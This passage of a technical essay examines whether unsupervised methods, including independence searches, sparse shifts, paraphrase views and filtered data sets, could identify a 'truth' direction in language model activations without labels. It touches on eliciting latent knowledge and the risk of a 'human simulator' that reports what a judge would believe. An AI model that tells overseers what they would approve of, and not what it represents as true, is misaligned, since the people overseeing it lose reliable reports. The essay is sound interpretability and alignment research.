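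T and B, rescaled to 0 and 1, meet this condition if the data include true beliefs, disbelieved truths and believed falsehoods. If people sometimes rejected truths but never accepted falsehoods, T − B would also take only the values 0 and 1, so "true but disbelieved" would wrongly qualify as a factor. Behr and Munk (2015), in *Identifiability for Blind Source Separation of Multiple Finite Alphabet Linear Mixtures*, similarly find that identifiability depends on which combinations of values occur, not how often. In their setting too, two sources that always agree cannot be separated.

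The method of Jaffe and colleagues takes time that grows exponentially with the number of factors. It handled 12 factors in under ten minutes on an ordinary computer, but an activation has thousands of dimensions. A kurtosis search needs less computation, but Bi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) prove in *A 1/R Law for Kurtosis Contrast in Balanced Mixtures* that the kurtosis of a direction that mixes R factors about equally shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/R. For a thousand independent coin flips mixed in equal shares, the kurtosis is −0.002, and the standard-error formula shows that reducing the error to that size takes about six million samples. A search that starts from a random direction therefore has very little signal to follow.

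It is also doubtful that truth has exactly two values. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found a separate signal for statements that are neither true nor false for the model. If a fifth of the statements had the value 0, the excess kurtosis of truth would rise from −2 to −1.75. A search for exactly two-valued features would then miss truth but still find many other properties, such as whether a sentence contains a negation.

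### Sources and topics as auxiliary variables

Some sources are more accurate than others, so the source of a statement could serve as the auxiliary variable u. Ravfogel and colleagues give some evidence that accuracy varies between texts. They used news articles in which annotators had marked whether each event really happened. Of the events with a definite label, 2.09 per cent were false. Two events from the same article were both false in 0.09 per cent of cases, about twice the rate expected if falsehoods were scattered at random.

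One proposed explanation for why language models represent truth at all is that false statements cluster within texts, so a model that has detected one can better predict the next. A small transformer trained on artificial sequences with this property first memorised the individual facts and then developed a linear truth direction.

A yes-or-no factor belongs to an exponential family of order one. The log-ratio of an observation's probabilities under two sources is then a weighted sum of the factors plus a constant, where each weight is the difference in that factor's log-odds between the two sources. At best, these log-ratios recover the factors up to a linear map.

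Even that requires truth to change differently from other properties. In a hypothetical set of four sources, truth and formal style are independent, and each property is scored as 0 or 1.

| Source | True statements | Formal statements | Log-odds of true | Log-odds of formal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 73% | 73% | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 88% | 88% | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 88% | 73% | 2 | 1 |

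Source 2 differs from source 1 by truth + formality, and source 3 differs from source 1 by 2 × (truth + formality). The second difference is a multiple of the first, so it adds no information, however many statements each source contains. Source 4 differs from source 1 by 2 × truth + formality, and adding it is enough to determine both properties up to a linear map. A search for two-valued features could then separate them. In practice, careful publications tend to be both accurate and formal, so a typical collection will look more like sources 1 to 3.

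The theory allows truth (T) and popular belief (B) to depend on each other, as long as the term linking them is the same in every source. This condition fails if the sources include both a website that debunks myths and an encyclopaedia, because the popular beliefs listed on the website are mostly false, while those in the encyclopaedia are mostly true. The difference between the two sources' log-densities then contains the product T·B.

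Topic is a worse choice for u than source. The theory requires the model to encode the factors the same way for every value of u, but studies with labelled statements found that the truth direction changes between kinds of statement. Topic also changes what statements are about far more than how often they are true.

### Paraphrases and translations as views

A sentence and its translation are two views that have the same truth value but different wording. The theorems on views guarantee recovery of everything the views share, and a good translation preserves the whole meaning. The recovered block therefore contains truth, topic, sentiment and popular belief, mixed in an unknown way. The same problem arises with paraphrases and with the activations of two different language models on the same sentence.

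Intersecting this block with a second one could isolate truth. The second block would require pairs of statements that share a truth value and have nothing else in common, such as "Paris is in France" and "Seven is a prime number". Assembling such pairs requires knowing that both statements are true or that both are false, so this approach also needs labels.

Pairing statements from the same article would be an easy substitute, but articles are not consistently true or false enough for this to work. According to figures from Ravfogel and colleagues, finding one false event in an article raises the chance that another is false from 2.1 to about 4.3 per cent. A false statement's partner would therefore still be true about 96 per cent of the time, while the two would nearly always share a topic, author and style. An encoder trained to match these pairs would keep the topic and discard truth.

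Pairing photographs with captions does not help single out truth either. Whether a caption is true depends on both the caption and the photograph, so truth is not a factor that the two share. Truth also does not vary in a collection where every caption is accurate.

### Pairs that change truth alone

Methods based on sparse shifts use pairs of statements in which some properties change and others stay the same. To separate truth from a rival property, they need some pairs that differ in truth but not in the rival, and others that differ in the rival but not in truth.

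The most important rival comes from the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group. In 2021 it described the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, or getting a model to report what it knows when people cannot fully check its answers. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) summarises the group's distinction between two ways a model might answer. A "direct translator" reports what the model itself represents, and a "human simulator" reports what a human judge would infer from limited evidence.

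A judge who has read only a company's accounts may believe that the company is solvent, while a model that has also read the company's internal emails represents it as bankrupt. Let H be 1 if the judge would believe a statement and −1 otherwise. H is harder to distinguish from truth than popular belief is, because a careful judge is wrong less often than the public and is more consistent.

A language model can encode truth and someone's beliefs separately. Sturgeon and colleagues trained a probe on Llama 3.3 70B to distinguish falsehoods that a historical figure's era accepted, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", from falsehoods it rejected. The probe was 95.2 per cent accurate, and its direction had a cosine of −0.003 with the truth direction. An invertible linear map would change that angle, so the scores on the truth probe are better evidence. True statements that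 the era accepted averaged 0.41 on the truth probe, while falsehoods averaged −1.10 if the era accepted them and −0.97 if it did not.

These probes used labels, and the researchers could write the statements because they know more than Darwin did. They would have to know more than the best present-day judge to write pairs of statements that differ in truth but get the same verdict from that judge.

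Random pairing avoids this obstacle. If T and H agree 90 per cent of the time, in the same proportions as T and B earlier, then truth alone changes in 9 per cent of random pairs, the judge's verdict alone in another 9 per cent, and both in 41 per cent. The theorem behind sparse shift autoencoders does not require knowing which factors changed in each pair.

However, it requires changes of continuously varying size, and a two-valued factor can change only by a fixed amount. The table shows the average number of encoder outputs that change between two randomly chosen statements.

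| The encoder's two outputs | Average number that change |
|---|---|
| T and H | 1.00 |
| T + H and T − H | 0.77 |
| T and T − H | 0.69 |
| H and T − H | 0.69 |

When truth (T) and the judge's verdict (H) both change, they almost always change in the same direction, so T − H stays the same. A search for the sparsest encoder therefore returns the disagreement between truth and the judge, much as the kurtosis search returned the disagreement between truth and popular belief. Its other output is either truth or the judge's verdict, and sparsity does not determine which.

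Graded confidence would let truth change by varying amounts, but truth would then hardly ever stay fixed between two statements, and the theorem needs pairs in which it does. For example, truth would change slightly between a statement the model represents as 97 per cent likely and one it represents as 98 per cent likely.

When truth has two values, sparsity favours T and H on questions that judges get wrong often enough. If truth and the verdict were independent and agreed only half the time, T and H would still average 1.00, while the other encoders in the table would average 1.125 or more. However, reliable labels are hardest to find for the questions that judges often get wrong.

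### Data sets selected by truth

In *From Causal to Concept-Based Representation Learning*, Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues prove a theorem about recovering a few chosen concepts without recovering the rest, which seems well suited to this problem. They model the data as x = f(Z), where f is an unknown nonlinear function and Z may have thousands of dimensions. A one-dimensional concept is a direction a in the space of Z, and its value for an observation is a·Z.

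The observer has a base data set and several others that someone made by filtering it. To filter for red objects, for instance, a person looks through a collection of photographs and keeps those that look red. In the model, the chance of keeping an observation falls off as a Gaussian function of the distance between a·Z and a target value b. A filter may also use several concepts at once. The main assumptions are:

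- The function f is differentiable and never maps two values of Z to the same observation.
- The concepts' directions are linearly independent.
- The filters combine the concepts in sufficiently varied ways, and their target values vary too.
- For any two concepts, some filter uses the first without the second.

The data then determine each concept's value up to order, scale and shift. For n concepts, n + 2 data sets, including the base set, are typically enough. Identifying five concepts among a thousand latent dimensions therefore takes about seven data sets, whereas adapting the proof for identifiable variational autoencoders would require eleven. The observer does not need to know which concepts each filter used.

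For a single concept, the method reduces to something familiar. Write t = a·Z for the truth value of a statement and σ² for the variance of the filter's noise. Filtering with target b changes the log-density by −(t − b)²/(2σ²) plus a constant. If one filter aims for true statements, with b = 1, and another for false ones, with b = −1, the difference between their log-densities is

2t/σ² + a constant.

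A classifier that tells the two filtered sets apart therefore learns truth up to scale and shift. But this classifier is a probe trained on labels, because someone selected the statements in one set as true and those in the other as false.

The last assumption in the list involves the human judge. A person who filters statements for truth keeps those that he or she believes, so the concept behind the filter is H, and the theorem correctly recovers H. Recovering T as well requires a filter that depends on truth rather than on anyone's opinion, such as keeping only the computer programs that pass a test, or only the weather forecasts that came true. These filters still supply labels, which come from the world instead of a judge.

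Truth also fits the theorem's setting imperfectly. The proof assumes that Z has a probability density, which rules out a factor with exactly two values. Truthfulness may have more than one dimension. Rajendran and colleagues cite an earlier study of one attention head. After the researchers in that study removed the first probe's direction, a second probe still detected truth well.

Their experiment with a language model does not test the theorem, because they assumed that training had already undone the nonlinear mixing. They used labelled pairs of true and false answers to steer LLaMA, a 2023 model with 7 billion parameters. An existing method, inference-time intervention, adds a fixed vector to the outputs of selected attention heads. The best version of that method used the average difference between true and false answers, which makes sense in their framework because differences unrelated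 to truth should roughly cancel in the average. Their own version, the steering matrix, gives more weight to pairs whose questions resemble the current one.

The table gives accuracy on the multiple-choice part of TruthfulQA and the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's predictions before and after steering. The results are now mainly of historical interest.

| Steering method | Accuracy | Change in predictions |
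|---|---|---|
| None | 25.7% | 0 |
| Random direction | 25.8% | 0.02 |
| Contrast-consistent search | 26.2% | 0.06 |
| Direction of a labelled probe | 27.0% | 0.06 |
| Average difference | 28.8% | 0.27 |
| Steering matrix | 29.5% | 0.41 |

The steering matrix beat the average difference by 0.7 percentage points, but its reported uncertainty over three random seeds was 2 points. The matrix also disturbed the model's other predictions more. The direction from contrast-consistent search, the only one in the table found without truth labels, added half a point.

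### Giving the feature a name

Suppose one of these methods worked perfectly and returned a thousand two-valued features, one of which is truth. The theorems don't determine the features' order or signs, so there are 2,000 candidates, counting each feature and its opposite. Identifying truth among them requires outside information, though perhaps not much.

A candidate unrelated to truth matches a random label half the time. After 18 labels, the chance that any such candidate has matched them all is below 1 per cent. Ruling out a rival that agrees with truth 90 per cent of the time takes 44 random labels at the same confidence, and ruling out one that agrees 99 per cent of the time takes 459. These counts assume that the labels are correct and that the model has learned all the answers.

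Choosing the statements carefully reduces the number needed much further. Given the candidate features, a researcher can compute where any two disagree and look for a statement there with a known answer. One such statement is enough to decide between two noise-free features. Establishing an answer might take an expensive measurement or a long proof, but the researcher would need only a few answers.

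Labels from the judge cannot single out truth. H matches all of them, while truth disagrees with the label on any statement the judge gets wrong. Restricting the labels to easy questions does not help, because truth and H both match all of those labels.

Looking for features without labels may not greatly reduce the number of labels needed. Rajendran and colleagues report that inference-time intervention can make models more truthful with only a few dozen labelled examples. The better reason to look for features this way is that the labels are then used only to choose from a list fixed beforehand. A few wrong labels could lead to the wrong choice, but they could not produce a new feature that blends truth with the labeller's mistakes.

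The sign is easier to settle than the order. Truth and its opposite behave differently under "and". If A is true and B is false, "A and B" is false. The opposite feature is −1 for A, 1 for B and 1 for "A and B", so it follows the rule for "or". Checking a few conjunctions therefore reveals the sign, and this requires knowing what "and" means but not which statements are true. Negation can't reveal the sign because it flips both truth and its opposite.

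The same check can rule out some rivals to truth, such as majority belief. Suppose one person believes both A and B, a second believes only A, and a third believes only B. Two of the three believe A and two believe B, but only one believes "A and B", so majority belief can break the rule for "and". The check can't rule out the beliefs of a single consistent judge, because they follow the rule too.

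The theorem of Jaffe and colleagues leaves only the order of the factors undetermined, but it assumes that an observation is zero when every factor is zero. Activations generally have an offset, so the theorem doesn't settle the sign without such a check. Jaffe and colleagues suggest that a factor that is always 1 could represent this offset. This seems to be a mistake, because subtracting any other factor from the constant factor also gives only zeros and ones. Their uniqueness condition then fails, and the sign remains undetermined.

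Experiments on the model could also help in naming a feature. *Believe It or Not* (2025) examines false claims that researchers had implanted in models by prompting or further training. According to standard truth probes, the models' representations of these claims came to resemble their representations of known truths more than of known falsehoods. Implanting a falsehood does not change what is true or what a well-informed judge believes, so a candidate feature that changes along with the implanted claim probably tracks what the model represents as true.

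One exception is that further training on documents that repeat a falsehood also changes the model's representation of what people write. Ravfogel and colleagues define truth in their artificial data as the answer that appears most often in training. Under that definition, truth is the same as what most of the training text asserts, so the implanting test does not separate them.

A candidate's effect on behaviour is another clue. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) applied probes trained on ordinary true and false statements to models' own answers. The probes seemed to track the model's belief more than the truth, and their scores predicted whether the model would take back an answer. Sturgeon and colleagues found a weaker relationship in role-playing models. When someone challenged a claim, the model defended it about 7 per cent of the time if the probe score was one standard deviation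 below average, and 27 per cent if it was one above. Such tests favour features that the model uses, but a model trained for its judges' approval might also use H.

The verdicts below assume that nobody has supplied truth labels, except where the table mentions them.

| Condition | What it demands of truth | Is that plausible? | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Truth varies independently of popular belief and every other factor | No, unless someone balances the statements using labels | Order and sign; if the condition fails, which mixture of truth and belief comes out |
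| Two values | Truth is always one of two values | Doubtful, given "neither" and graded confidence | Which two-valued feature is truth, and its sign |
| Source or topic | Truth becomes more or less common between sources, and not in step with style or belief | The first part is plausible, the second is not | A linear mixing of truth with whatever else changes |
| Paraphrases and translations | Truth stays the same while its rivals change | No, because the whole meaning stays the same | Everything inside the block of shared meaning |
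| Sparse shifts | Truth sometimes changes while the judge's verdict does not, and by varying amounts | Random pairs meet the first part, but two-valued truth fails the second | Order and sign; with two-valued truth and a judge who is usually right, also whether the encoder finds truth or the verdict |
| Data sets selected by truth | Some selection depends on truth and not on the judge's belief | Only with labels that come from outside the judge | Order, sign, scale and shift |
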